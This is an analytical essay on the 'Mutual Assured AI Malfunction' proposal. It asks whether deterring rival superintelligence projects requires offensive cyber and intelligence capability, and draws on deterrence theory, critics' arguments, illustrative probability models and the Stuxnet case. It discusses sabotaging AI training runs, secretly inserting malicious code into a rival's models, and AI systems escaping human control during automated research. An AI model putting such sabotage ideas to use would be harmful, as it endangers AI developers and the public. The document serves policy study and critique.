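# Does deterring dangerous AI projects require military AI? Cyber and intelligence capabilities in AI deterrence proposals

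## What AI deterrence proposals ask states to be able to do

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is a proposal for managing rivalry between states that might build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. States would deter each other from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage any project that attempted it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) introduced the idea in March 2025. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit; Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang was then chief executive of Scale AI, which supplies training data. The name alludes to mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War situation in which either nuclear superpower could have destroyed the other even after suffering a first strike.

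Deterrence is only one part of the paper, which also proposes keeping dangerous AI out of the hands of rogue actors and using AI to make the United States more competitive. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a survey of how scholars borrow from nuclear strategy, discusses MAIM alongside another deterrence proposal, published in 2022 by Baum and colleagues. They suggest that rival AI powers could coexist fairly peacefully if each credibly threatened to retaliate for attacks on its essential AI infrastructure. In their proposal, the threat protects AI projects, whereas in MAIM it is directed at them.

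A state that threatens to sabotage a rival's AI project must be able to find out what the rival's laboratory is doing and damage its work. States give such jobs to intelligence agencies and military cyber units, and if those bodies use AI for them, the AI is military AI. A policy that holds back one dangerous use of AI may therefore encourage another. Restraint here means that a state holds back from AI development that rivals would see as a threat to their survival. Militarization means building or adapting AI for offensive use by armed forces and intelligence agencies.

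### Deterrence, denial, punishment and red lines

Deterrence means discouraging an action by influencing what the other side expects to result from it. *What Deters and Why* (Mazarr, Chan and colleagues, 2018), a RAND Corporation study for the US Army, treats threats as one part of dissuasion, a wider effort that also includes reassuring a potential aggressor so that it sees no need to attack.

Deterrence by denial works by making the action likely to fail. A state may decide against invading an island because it expects its landing force to lose. Deterrence by punishment relies on the threat of harm beyond failure, such as a nuclear strike on the invader's cities even if the landing succeeded.

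MAIM is mostly a form of deterrence by denial. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, describes it as preemption, in which a state disrupts a superintelligence project when it perceives an imminent threat rather than retaliating after an attack. To threaten denial, a state must be able to reach a particular project and set it back, whereas a state that threatens punishment can use whatever force it already has against anything its rival values.

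A red line is the action that triggers the threatened response. PONARS Eurasia's *All Blushes of Autumn*, a memo on Russia's threats during the war in Ukraine, uses a definition by the French strategist Bruno Tertrais, in which a state tries to influence an adversary's intentions, mostly through public statements, by naming a threshold and how it will respond if the adversary deliberately crosses it. Clarity seems to help deterrence. Mazarr and colleagues examined 39 cases since 1945 in which the United States tried to deter attacks on other countries, and found no failures when Washington had been entirely clear about its interests and intent.

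Hendrycks and Khoja still see value in ambiguity. They cite the American power grid as an example. US generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, but nobody has said exactly how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has taken the grid down. The example is suggestive at best, since rivals may have had other reasons to leave the grid alone.

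### Why a rival's project would look like a threat to survival

The argument for MAIM starts from the dangers a state faces when a rival approaches superintelligence. The rival may lose control of the system, which could then threaten everyone, or it may keep control and be able to dominate everyone else. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that a great power would see either outcome as a threat to its existence and would act before the project finished.

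The second half of the dilemma depends on what a state could do if it alone had superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja imagine a state using its exclusive access to superhuman scientists and engineers to design "superweapons", including advanced missile defences, new generations of drones, and cyberweapons of comprehensive destructive power. They emphasize how quickly such a state could invent and field new weapons more than any single weapon. In the extreme case, it might blunt its rivals' nuclear forces and so escape the deterrent that has restrained great powers since the 1940s. Promises would not help much. In their example, Russia would not be reassured if the United States promised to use its superintelligence only for peaceful purposes.

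Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* breaks the argument into steps, taking the United States as the leader in AI and China as the state that feels threatened. The steps are that China expects near-total disempowerment if the United States alone reaches artificial superintelligence (ASI), China therefore attacks American AI projects, and the United States backs down rather than risk a world war. Delaney puts the chance that China expects this at about 70%, partly because even an early superintelligence might struggle to neutralise a nuclear arsenal. A state can keep its command systems off any network, and a few dozen surviving warheads would be enough to retaliate. Multiplying the probabilities of all the steps, he estimates a roughly one in four chance that such threats or attacks delay American AI development by six months or more.

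According to the paper, a lead of a few months could turn into dominance through an "intelligence recursion", meaning fully autonomous AI research in which AI systems design their successors. Today, AI systems assist human researchers. In a recursion, a developer might run 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times human speed, all working without a break. Peter Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, and Delaney object that the United States and China are probably only months apart, so neither could get decisively ahead. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion could turn a small gap into a large one, and they point out that leading AI companies are planning for it.

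Recursion is also where the danger of losing control is greatest, because humans would be supervising least while the systems changed fastest. For both reasons, it is MAIM's main example of what to deter and the closest thing it has to a red line. But Delaney calls it fuzzy and continuous, because a developer can hand research over to machines gradually. A rival would also need to know how much of a laboratory's research still involves people, which satellite images can't show. A state that adopts this red line would therefore need to do a lot of spying.

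### The ladder from espionage to war

Hendrycks and colleagues call any attack on a rival's AI project a "maiming attack", and they order a state's options by severity. The mildest is espionage, in which intelligence agencies secretly learn what the rival is building. Next is covert sabotage, in which insiders or hackers degrade the project without revealing themselves, leaving the rival with a poor model and perhaps no idea why. Overt cyberattacks go further and visibly disrupt a data centre or the services it depends on. Physical strikes on the facilities are more severe still, though Hendrycks and colleagues think they are probably unnecessary. In dire circumstances, a state may turn to wider hostilities and threaten things unrelated to AI.

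Hendrycks and Khoja expect early, limited interference to show a rival how uneasy other states have become and that they are prepared to go further. A developer that presses on has to spend heavily on protection, which leaves less for research. One that hardens its facilities and refuses to negotiate gives its rivals evidence of hostile intent.

Delaney's list is longer and more severe, escalating from cyberattacks on training runs and data centres to unattributed physical sabotage, the assassination of leading researchers, conventional missile strikes and the use of nuclear weapons. He thinks the likelihood falls steeply as the actions escalate. States already treat cyberattacks on one another as normal, but missile strikes on a rival's civilian AI projects are far outside current norms. If he is right, states would mostly use offensive cyber operations, which means entering or disrupting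 another party's computer systems without permission, to spy or to cause damage.

Hendrycks and Khoja thought in September 2025 that states could already do this. Frontier AI development, the work of building the most capable general-purpose models, then relied on data centres too large and hot to bury easily. Security at most laboratories was, in their words, "remarkably lax". The supply chain for the best AI chips was fragile enough that a powerful state could block it for months or years.

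*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which analyses a similar arrangement called "Threat of Sabotage", adds that security at the main projects must be strong enough to keep the technology from terrorists and criminals, yet weak enough for rival states to spy on the projects and sabotage them. Delaney argues that supporters of MAIM should therefore not want laboratories to reach the highest grade of cybersecurity, because that would leave rivals only physical attack. The proposal thus asks states to limit their own defences as well as maintain the ability to attack.

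### Where the paper pulls in two directions

In their deterrence chapter and again in their conclusion, Hendrycks and colleagues advise states to expand their arsenal of cyberattacks for disabling threatening AI projects. They reason that a state that can stop a project with a cyberattack has less cause to bomb it.

The chapter on competitiveness presents the same kind of capability differently, listing AI in cyber offense as one of three military priorities for a country that needs to stay strong. The appendix treats it as a hazard, listing highly sophisticated cyberattack capability as one of three critical capabilities that policy should watch, along with world-class virology and fully autonomous AI research. The discussion of what a state with a large AI lead might do to its rivals includes an AI cyberweapon among the possible superweapons.

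These passages do not contradict one another outright. A reader can want states to have a tool that spoils one training run and still fear a far more destructive weapon that could destroy a country's infrastructure. But the paper recommends expanding the arsenal, and expansion has no natural stopping point. A state that followed all of the paper's advice at once would improve its cyberattacks to preserve stability, put AI into cyber offense to stay competitive, and watch its rivals for signs of the same capability.

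*Superintelligence Strategy* does not propose a voluntary moratorium on AI development, partly because armed forces often want the hazardous capabilities that a moratorium would rule out. That is a fair objection to a moratorium, and it matters for MAIM too, since the armed forces that want these capabilities would also carry out MAIM's threats.

In the paper's defence, its appendix states that it does not advocate attacks on rivals, and much of the text is a forecast. Delaney separates a descriptive MAIM, the claim that states will threaten each other's projects regardless of what anyone recommends, from a normative MAIM, the claim that a stable version of this is the safest path available and that people should help bring it about. On the descriptive reading, states will build cyber arsenals aimed at AI laboratories anyway, so the proposal can hardly be blamed for them. Hendrycks and Khoja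 rely on this reading when they write that spying on rivals' technology and preparing to disrupt it is the mandate of intelligence and cyber agencies "even in low-stakes situations". But advice to expand an arsenal is normative, so the proposal should also be judged on how a larger arsenal would affect the competition it is meant to calm.

### Three claims inside one

People who say that restraint and militarization are inseparable are making several claims, each supported by a different kind of evidence.

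1. Stopping a rival's AI project needs a standing ability to spy on it and damage it.
2. That ability needs advanced AI.
3. AI built for this purpose is also general military power.

The proposals themselves give the most support to the need for a standing ability. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* says deterrence requires red lines that rivals can monitor, the ability to carry out a threat such as corrupting a training run, and the will to do it. It also says governments may move too slowly to develop the methods in time, which is a reason to think that a state cannot improvise them in a crisis. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that MAIM depends on watching rivals' progress and that this is harder than MAIM's proponents admit.

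A state could instead cut off the supply of chips or rely on missiles it already owns. It would still need to know about the project, but it would not need to be able to hack it. Agreed inspections might one day replace some of the spying.

The text is much less clear about whether the ability requires advanced AI. States were breaking into each other's networks long before large language models existed, and a cyber arsenal need not contain any AI. Skilled human hackers may be enough if laboratories are as poorly defended as Hendrycks and Khoja described. But if laboratories improve their security, particularly by using AI for defence, an attacker with older methods could fall behind. The answer therefore depends on how fast defences improve and how much AI adds to an attacker's skill, the second of which researchers can measure.

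Whether sabotage tools amount to general military power depends on how narrow they are. Software that works only against one company's training system has little other use, and it becomes outdated when the company changes its equipment. An AI system that can break into an unfamiliar network on its own would work equally well against a power company or a defence ministry. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), a critique of the case for racing, goes further and argues that to stay competitive under a deterrence regime, a state needs AI systems that strongly favour its own side while policing its rivals. Such systems would be a broad strategic asset, useful for much more than breaking into data centres. Work outside the MAIM debate offers less direct support. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* reports that scholars agree a race in AI technology *could* include an arms race in military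 applications, which leaves open whether a threat of sabotage would cause one.

The word "militarization" can also mean two quite different things. In the weak sense, a state has some hacking capability, perhaps including some AI tools, that it could use against a rival's AI project. Existing agencies would run it, and it could stay at roughly its present size. MAIM clearly requires something like this unless other means of stopping a project are sufficient, and the major powers have had it for years. Militarization in this sense is a poor objection to MAIM, because rejecting the proposal would not remove the capability.

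In a strong sense, militarization means an open-ended military AI build-up. Each state would use its best models for attack, find that its rivals had hardened their systems or built better attackers, and seek more capable models. This would defeat the proposal's purpose. The build-up would need the most advanced AI a country could produce, so states would be advancing the development they were threatening each other to slow. A rival could also reasonably see the programme as a bid for dominance.

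MAIM leads to militarization in the strong sense only if all three claims hold. If a state must maintain the ability to spy and sabotage but people can do most of the work, the result is a familiar kind of intelligence competition with a new target. If the work needs advanced AI but the resulting tools stay narrow, governments could in principle cap them.

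## Theory: what makes a threat of sabotage credible

A state needs a standing ability to spy on and damage a rival's AI project only if its threats would fail without one. MAIM's critics have tested the proposal against long-debated theories of what makes a threat work. The most systematic test is *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that favours an international halt to dangerous AI development. Drawing on Michael Mazarr's research on deterrence, Abecassis lists seven conditions that a threat has to meet.

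### Which conditions need spies and hackers

Some of the seven conditions can be met without cyber or intelligence capability. A state can choose a sensible red line without it, for example, but usually needs it to check whether a rival has crossed that line.

| Condition | What would meet it | Does it need spying or hacking? |
|---|---|---|
| A state cannot take the unwanted action without crossing the red line | A well-chosen red line | No |
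| Rivals can monitor the red line | Information about what laboratories are doing | Spying, unless inspectors supply the information |
| Rivals can communicate the red line clearly | Diplomacy and public statements | No |
| The threatened state believes that its rival can act | A working means of stopping the project | Hacking, unless missiles or control of the chip supply would do |
| The threatened state believes that its rival would act | Resolve, and an option that leaders could bring themselves to use | Indirectly, because hacking is easier to order than a missile strike |
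| The threatened cost outweighs what the project could gain | Near-certain failure of the project, or severe punishment | Hacking, if the state relies on making the project fail |
| The threatened state responds to costs and benefits | Leaders who care about risk | No |

Missiles could in principle satisfy the conditions on ability and cost without any hacking, but a threat to use them is hard to believe. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. They add that leaders might still risk war, as Washington did in the Cuban missile crisis, if they could see a rival's systems rapidly improving themselves. Otherwise, a rival is more likely to believe a threat of cyberattack, since states already carry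 out such attacks.

Abecassis thinks the red line is MAIM's main weakness. A state that waits until its rival has automated its research reacts about as late as it can. If the line is drawn earlier, at the *ability* to automate research, a developer could cross it unintentionally. New models tend to improve across the board, so a developer that only wants a better programming assistant may also get a better AI researcher. Developers cannot reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, and they can keep improving it after training, for instance with software that lets it carry out longer tasks.

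In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), participants disagreed about whether red lines would work. One said that the more concrete a red line becomes, the less it has to do with the danger people worry about.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, leaving rivals time to act. They accept that a threshold as vague as "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, usually meaning AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks) would not shape expectations. But they think states could start with a somewhat ambiguous line and clarify it by talking to each other, and that if talking failed, a mild early attack would show a rival where the line was.

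It is harder to say how a state would know that a rival had crossed the line. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that the threat of a maiming attack gives states the leverage to demand inspections. Abecassis calls this circular, because a state cannot credibly threaten to respond to something it cannot see, and it could see it only after the threat had secured inspections. Hendrycks and Khoja write that deterrence can begin with what each state can do alone and develop into international verification. This avoids the circularity, but only by putting espionage first, so a state that wanted inspections would have to spy competently for some time before it could get them.

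Abecassis would rather draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres. Rivals could monitor these more easily, with less need for spies inside laboratories. But states would then be threatening ordinary AI development as well as the dangerous kind, and would delay some of its benefits.

### Whether sabotage stops a project or only delays it

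Deterrence by denial works only if the rival expects to fail. Abecassis argues that sabotage would slow an AI project without stopping it. Developers track a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice interference and could return to an earlier saved version. An attack that destroyed hardware would have to reach chips of different makes in many places, run by different operators who could cut the power once they noticed. He points out that even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of the machines it could have reached.

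Wildeford and Delaney similarly argue that after a physical attack, a developer could rebuild the data centre or move the training run elsewhere. It could also spread the work across many sites, or build underground if the project mattered enough. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (2026), goes further and says that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

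These arguments rest on engineering and military judgement, and nobody has tested them on a frontier AI project. They are strongest for damage that a developer notices quickly. They are weaker for damage it can't find, because a saved copy is not much help to a developer who doesn't know which copies are clean. Delaney suggests that China might hide malicious code in an American training run, or merely claim to have done so, and that the United States might then be unable to trust its own models for military work.

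Hendrycks and Khoja's main response is that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined rival. States would encourage a rival to use safer methods by threatening the riskiest ones most, and the cost of hardening would slow the rival down even if no attack came.

### Why give up a project that you might not lose?

In their commentary *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr raise what may be the most awkward objection to MAIM. A state loses its project whether it gives in to a MAIM threat or defies the threat and is successfully attacked. If the two outcomes are equally bad, the state has no reason to give in, because defiance at least leaves a chance that the attack will fail.

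This objection depends on three quantities. Let V be what a state expects to gain by completing its project, p the chance that sabotage stops it, and C everything the state would lose by continuing but keep by giving in. Continuing is worthwhile when (1 − p) × V is greater than C, so sabotage deters only if p is greater than 1 − C/V.

The RAND objection is in effect that C is close to zero, in which case only certain failure would deter. To use invented numbers, if V is 100 and C is 10, sabotage has to succeed more than 90% of the time to deter. If C is 50, it has to succeed more than half the time.

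Hendrycks and Khoja can fairly answer that C is not zero. They want states to aim their threats specifically at recursion, so a state that gave in would keep the rest of its AI industry, whereas an attack might damage data centres that the rest of the industry also uses. C also includes the money spent on hardening and the hostility that defiance would provoke. However, this answer needs a workable distinction between dangerous and ordinary projects, which is hard to draw if, as Abecassis objects, new models improve across the board.

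The size of V matters just as much. The larger the prize, the more certain sabotage has to be to deter a state, and Hendrycks and colleagues describe the prize as close to permanent dominance. Abecassis concludes that only delaying such a prize would not deter a highly motivated state. MAIM would then have to rely on threats to attack targets unrelated to AI, which he considers far more dangerous. He allows that leaders are often averse to risk and might give up a project that looked worthwhile on paper if they expected to lose a huge investment.

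Better hacking is only one way to satisfy the inequality. It raises p, while threats of sanctions or military force raise C using power that states already have. Abecassis also sees promise in combining threats with credible promises to share the benefits of AI, which would lower V by making it less valuable to win alone. A state that relied mainly on punishment or reassurance would need relatively little AI for attack. MAIM's supporters emphasize denial because punishment is more likely to lead to war.

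### Preemption and the risk of retaliation

Much of the criticism of MAIM compares it with mutual assured destruction. Wildeford and Delaney list what made nuclear deterrence work. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, the victim can see it coming and knows who launched it, and enough of the victim's weapons would survive to devastate the attacker. They find few of these features in AI rivalry. A victim might not know who had sabotaged its project, and it is unclear whether a state could retaliate after an attack by a rival with far better AI.

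Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a preemptive threat should not be judged by the standards of a retaliatory one. A state that acts first doesn't need forces that can survive a first strike. It also doesn't need the victim to know who was responsible, since the risk of sabotage can discourage a project even if no one can identify the saboteur.

The game-theoretic paper *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) includes a simple model of a nuclear standoff. In it, a state gains by striking first only if the value of winning exceeds (I + (1 − π) × D) / π, where π is the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's arsenal, D is the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and I is a fixed cost of acting. For example, if D is 100 and I is 10 (invented numbers), victory has to be worth more than 120 when the strike has an even chance of working, and more than 1,000 when the chance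 is one in ten. Waiting is therefore safe when the rival can retaliate.

The paper argues that deterrence fails in a race to AGI because a state cannot retaliate once a rival dominates it or ruins it by losing control of the AI. Hendrycks and Khoja could agree that retaliation would be impossible and reply that this is why a state has to act before the project finishes.

The reply about retaliation is sound, but it deals only with the *saboteur's* need to retaliate. The victim may retaliate too, which Wildeford and Delaney call the biggest problem with MAIM's credibility. They note that the United States threatened a nuclear response to cyberattacks in its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, and that a missile strike on a data centre would be even more provocative. They describe an alternative policy in which the United States promises massive retaliation for maiming attacks, hardens its laboratories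 and deliberately makes its progress hard to judge.

American policy may already be moving that way. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), an agenda for the field of AI security, recommends a national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging American AI. It suggests that Washington commit to responses such as economic sanctions and diplomatic consequences. If the United States adopted such a strategy and rivals believed it, maiming attacks would become riskier.

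The reply about attribution has a drawback, because a state can't get the full benefit of both secrecy and a warning from the same operation. Anonymous sabotage protects the saboteur from retaliation, but Hendrycks and Khoja also want early attacks to show a rival that it has gone too far. A laboratory that blames a bad training run on its own engineers won't get that warning. To get the rival to change course, the saboteur has to let it know what the objection is, which usually reveals a good deal about who the saboteur is.

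The RAND critics also worry that the two sides would become dangerously nervous. In Mazarr's summary, each side would be trying to spot the critical moment in the other's progress, with no obvious threshold to look for, and might start a war over a mistake. A state that reached superintelligence before its rival struck could also block the strike. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but say that any race to superintelligence would have this problem, with or without MAIM.

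Under Mazarr's alternative, "Resilient Equilibrium", the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and would disperse and harden their AI infrastructure. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also proposes deterring conflict by making the AI industry more resilient. Mazarr's argument relies heavily on his expectation that superintelligence will arrive unevenly and in many small steps. If recursive self-improvement could give one side a decisive lead within months, promises would be hard to trust, and dispersing data centres would look like preparation for a breakout.

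His plan gives up the threat of sabotage but keeps the spying. It calls for learning as much as possible about AI programmes in China and elsewhere, and for continued investment in AI so that the United States doesn't fall behind. Even MAIM's critics want a strong intelligence capability, so the dispute over MAIM is about the ability to attack.

### The secrecy problem

A threat of sabotage can deter a rival only if the rival believes the state could damage its project. States can prove they have most kinds of weapons by showing them, since a missile, for example, still works after the enemy has seen it. Nuclear weapons lose the least by being shown, because there is no effective defence against them. Gartzke and Lindsay (2016) point out in *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* that nuclear powers can therefore be fairly open about their arsenals, which makes the balance of power easier to judge and reduces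 the danger of war through misunderstanding.

A hacking tool often depends on a weakness that the target doesn't know about. If the attacker demonstrates the tool, the target can fix the weakness. If the attacker only claims to have it, the target may not believe the claim. If the attacker says nothing, the target doesn't know it has anything to fear. Gartzke and Lindsay conclude that cyber operations are better used than threatened. This is a serious difficulty for MAIM, which depends on threats.

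Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, compare such capabilities to the device in the film *Dr. Strangelove* that would have deterred a nuclear attack if its Soviet builders had revealed it. They show that the problem is older than hacking. In the 1960s, the United States was very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines but kept this secret, fearing that the Soviets would make their submarines harder to find. A spy ring eventually revealed the secret, and the Americans needed years to recover part of the ability.

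Green and Long suggest asking how unique a capability is and how easily the adversary could counter it. At one extreme is an alleged American programme of the early 1980s called CANOPY WING, which aimed to disrupt Soviet military command. The Soviets could probably have fixed the weaknesses cheaply, so it made sense to hide the programme. At the other extreme, in 1983 the Reagan administration revealed that it had intercepted Soviet air defence communications, to prove that Moscow was lying about how it had shot down a Korean airliner. The ability to listen in was not unique, and the Soviets would have found it slow and expensive to change their procedures. In a later article, *Conceal or Reveal?*, they conclude that states are more likely to reveal a secret capability if they could duplicate it and if they doubt that the adversary could respond.

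A secret route into one laboratory's network does badly on both tests. The laboratory could close it quickly, and the attacker might take a long time to find another. But a state with an AI system that could regularly find new routes into well-defended networks could demonstrate the system on another target, or give up one route as proof, and still have a credible threat. Advanced AI would thus make the secrecy problem easier to solve. Because its threats must be believed, a state that follows MAIM would then have a reason to build general hacking systems and let its rivals know about them. Nobody in the MAIM debate seems to want that outcome.

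The problem has less drastic solutions. In the 1980s, the United States apparently let the Soviets learn that stealth aircraft worked while feeding them false information about how. In *Article Review 145*, a review of Green and Long's work, Holmes (2020) likewise recommends revealing what a force can do while hiding the technical details. Holmes also warns that a force performs badly with weapons it has never practised using, and extreme secrecy makes practice difficult. A state that had never rehearsed an attack on an AI data centre might learn only during the attack that its method didn't work.

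A vague threat could also be useful because the rival has to guess. Mahnken, in *Selective Disclosure*, notes that a state can reveal partial information to make competitors spend money on defences against something they don't fully understand. This supports Hendrycks and Khoja's claim that hardening would drain a rival's resources. But the same spending also makes the rival harder to sabotage, so the threat could push it into closing off the mildest forms of attack. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if laboratories became very resistant to hacking and other covert sabotage, MAIM would rest on the threat of missile strikes alone and become dangerously unstable.

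Gartzke and Lindsay worry most about secrecy in a nuclear crisis. Suppose one state has secretly disabled part of another's nuclear command system. The attacker knows it has an advantage but can't reveal it without losing it, and the victim goes on making nuclear threats it can no longer carry out. Each side then has good reason to expect the other to back down. Something similar, though less catastrophic, could happen with AI projects. A developer that believed its network was secure might press on with a recursion, while a rival secretly inside the network felt confident enough to let the confrontation continue.

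### Tools that expire

Cyberweapons also lose their value over time, even if nobody reveals them. In *A Matter of Time*, Smeets calls them transitory because they can cause harm only for a limited period. How long they last depends on the weakness they exploit, the access they need, what they do once inside, and the skills of attacker and defender. He argues that their limited lifespan favours great powers and changes how states have to fund their cyber programmes. It may also help to explain why states have deployed cyberweapons less than tools for espionage.

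CIRSD's *The Invisible Costs of Cyber Weapons*, a commentary on Smeets's work, points out that research and development is nearly the whole cost of a cyberweapon, whereas a tank usually costs more to produce than to develop. An army becomes stronger by buying more identical tanks, but a hundred copies of the same hacking tool are worth little more than one, because a single fix defeats them all. A state therefore has to develop different tools to enlarge its cyber arsenal, and if it stops developing new ones, it will soon have fewer that work.

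Lennart Maschmeyer, a political scientist who studies cyber conflict, describes another limit, a trade-off between speed, intensity and control. An attacker who improves one tends to lose some of the others. MAIM would need all three, because an attack on a recursion would have to come quickly, do enough damage to matter, and avoid spreading to hospitals or banks that used the same data centres. More staff and better tools might ease the trade-off, which gives a state another reason to invest in them.

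### The cybersecurity dilemma

A state that waited for a rival to cross a red line before breaking into its networks would probably be too late. Gartzke and Lindsay observe that the states behind Stuxnet and the 2015 attack on Ukraine's electricity distribution probed their targets cautiously for years before causing any disruption. If AI laboratories are at all well defended, a state must gain access in peacetime and maintain it for its threat to be credible.

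When a laboratory's security staff discover an intruder in their network, they cannot easily tell whether it is there only to read files or is preparing to destroy something, because both require getting in, avoiding notice and learning how the network works. Political scientists call it a "security dilemma" when one state's efforts to protect itself make others feel less safe. The scholar Ben Buchanan applied this idea to hacking as the "cybersecurity dilemma," in which an intrusion made for self-protection looks to its target like preparation for attack.

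Lindsay (2019), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons*, describes the same double purpose for intrusions into nuclear command systems. Adversaries have reason to penetrate these systems to gather intelligence in peacetime and to help destroy the other side's nuclear forces in wartime. A state that found such an intrusion during a crisis would have to consider whether an attack had begun.

MAIM would probably worsen the dilemma. Governments routinely tolerate espionage, partly because they assume most intruders only want information. If a rival had announced that it would sabotage AI projects, a government would be safest assuming that any intruder in a laboratory was preparing to do so. Delaney adds that AI infrastructure is closely tied to economic and military power, so an attack might seem more aggressive than the attacker intended.

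The spying can also make an attack less likely. If China could see that no American laboratory was close to a recursion, it would have less reason to attack, and the same is true in reverse. But a laboratory that discovered an intruder would normally remove it and improve its security, leaving the rival knowing less than before. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, which also treats stability as dependent on such visibility, warns that it is hard to predict how much visibility states will have. If states could agree on inspections, they could observe each other's laboratories without breaking in.

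### Does a better arsenal keep adding deterrence?

All of this seems to push states towards larger arsenals that they constantly renew. The following example uses invented numbers to show how far the pressure goes.

Suppose a state has a 0.7 chance of detecting a dangerous project in time. If it does, it makes four independent attempts at sabotage, each with a 0.3 chance of success. All four fail with probability 0.7⁴, or about 0.24, so at least one succeeds with probability of about 0.76. Multiplying by the chance of detection gives a chance of about 0.53 that the state sabotages the project.

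Now suppose the state improves its hacking until each attempt succeeds with probability 0.6. The total rises to 0.68. It would also reach 0.68 if the state instead raised detection to 0.9. Even perfect hackers could never push the total above the chance of detection, since nobody can sabotage a project they don't know about. At some point, more hacking skill adds very little, and a state that wants a stronger deterrent should improve its intelligence.

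This result would reassure anyone worried about militarization, because it suggests a natural limit, but it holds only if one successful attack is enough. If Abecassis is right that sabotage only causes delay, what matters is whether the total delay erases the rival's lead. In April 2025, Wildeford and Delaney put China about six months behind the United States. If the leader is six months ahead and each successful attack delays it by two months, three of the four attempts would have to succeed to erase the lead.

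| What the state does | Detection | Success per attempt | Attempts | Chance of at least one hit | Chance of a delay of six months or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting position | 0.7 | 0.3 | 4 | 0.53 | 0.06 |
| Improves detection | 0.9 | 0.3 | 4 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| Improves hacking | 0.7 | 0.6 | 4 | 0.68 | 0.33 |
| Makes more attempts | 0.7 | 0.3 | 8 | 0.66 | 0.31 |

Better detection and better hacking are equally useful when one successful attack is enough, but when the state needs several, better detection barely helps. Doubling either the success rate or the number of attempts makes a long delay about five times as likely. Detection still sets the upper limit on the chance of a long delay, but the state starts so far below that limit that it has good reason to keep investing in attack. Whether MAIM encourages a build-up of offensive AI therefore depends heavily on how long each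 attack sets a project back.

The example overstates the attacker's chances in some ways. It treats the attempts as independent, but if all four relied on the same weakness, they would succeed or fail together, and the chance of a hit would fall from 0.53 to 0.21. The laboratory would also look for other attacks after finding one. If its defences improved enough to cut the success rate of each attempt from 0.3 to 0.1, the chance of a hit would fall to 0.24. A state would have to keep developing new tools to maintain the same chance of a hit.

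It also leaves out false alarms. A state can raise its chance of catching a dangerous project by acting on weaker evidence, but it would then attack more harmless projects too, which is the mistake the RAND critics fear most. Raising the chance of detection from 0.7 to 0.9 is valuable only if the gain comes from better information.

A recursion would make the timing matter more. The developer would lose much more research in each month that the machines stood idle than it would now, so two months might be a severe loss. The attacker would also have less time for its attempts and would depend more on access it had already gained.

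A state would need fewer attacks if each one did more damage. A single attack that set the rival back by seven months would erase a six-month lead, and the limit set by detection would matter again. A few destructive tools would then be enough, and the state would have less need to keep improving them. But it would be relying on the kind of attack that a nuclear-armed rival is most likely to answer with force.

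## Past sabotage campaigns and war games

States have already run operations much like those MAIM describes, mostly against nuclear and missile programmes. The few known cases give some idea of how long a state needs to prepare, how much delay it gains and what becomes of its tools afterwards. They are public only because somebody found the code, leaked a secret or accused a rival. Operations that worked perfectly, and those that failed before doing anything, are mostly missing from the public record.

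### Stuxnet and the Iranian centrifuges

The United States and Israel built the Stuxnet computer worm to damage the centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant. The timeline in journalist Kim Zetter's Zero Day article, *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests, Likely in Iran*, begins in November 2005, when the developers registered the internet domains they would use to communicate with the worm. Early in 2006, they tested it in the United States, and President George W. Bush authorized the operation after seeing the results. A Dutch mole installed it in Iran in the autumn of 2007. The first attack took two capable states about two years to arrange and depended on a human agent.

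The Stuxnet worm made centrifuges spin out of control while showing their operators normal readings. Its makers wanted to cause gradual damage that Iranian engineers couldn't explain, which would slow the nuclear programme and allow more time for negotiations. Nobody detected the worm for three years.

The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group that studies nuclear programmes, estimated in 2010 that Iran had taken about 1,000 centrifuges, roughly a tenth of those installed, out of service around the time of the worst damage. This is close to the 11% that Abecassis cites. Estimates of the delay differ more. David Sanger of the *New York Times* reported in 2012 that Obama administration officials put it at eighteen months to two years, while sceptics pointed out that Iran's enrichment had recovered.

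If one operation could set an AI laboratory back by two years, it would erase any lead the United States or China is likely to have, and the objection that sabotage only causes delay would be much weaker. But saboteurs' knowledge of an AI laboratory could go out of date sooner than their knowledge of a centrifuge plant, because the laboratory might replace its chips and much of its software within two years. A centrifuge plant uses thousands of copies of the same machine and changes slowly, so what the saboteurs learned in 2005 was still useful in 2007.

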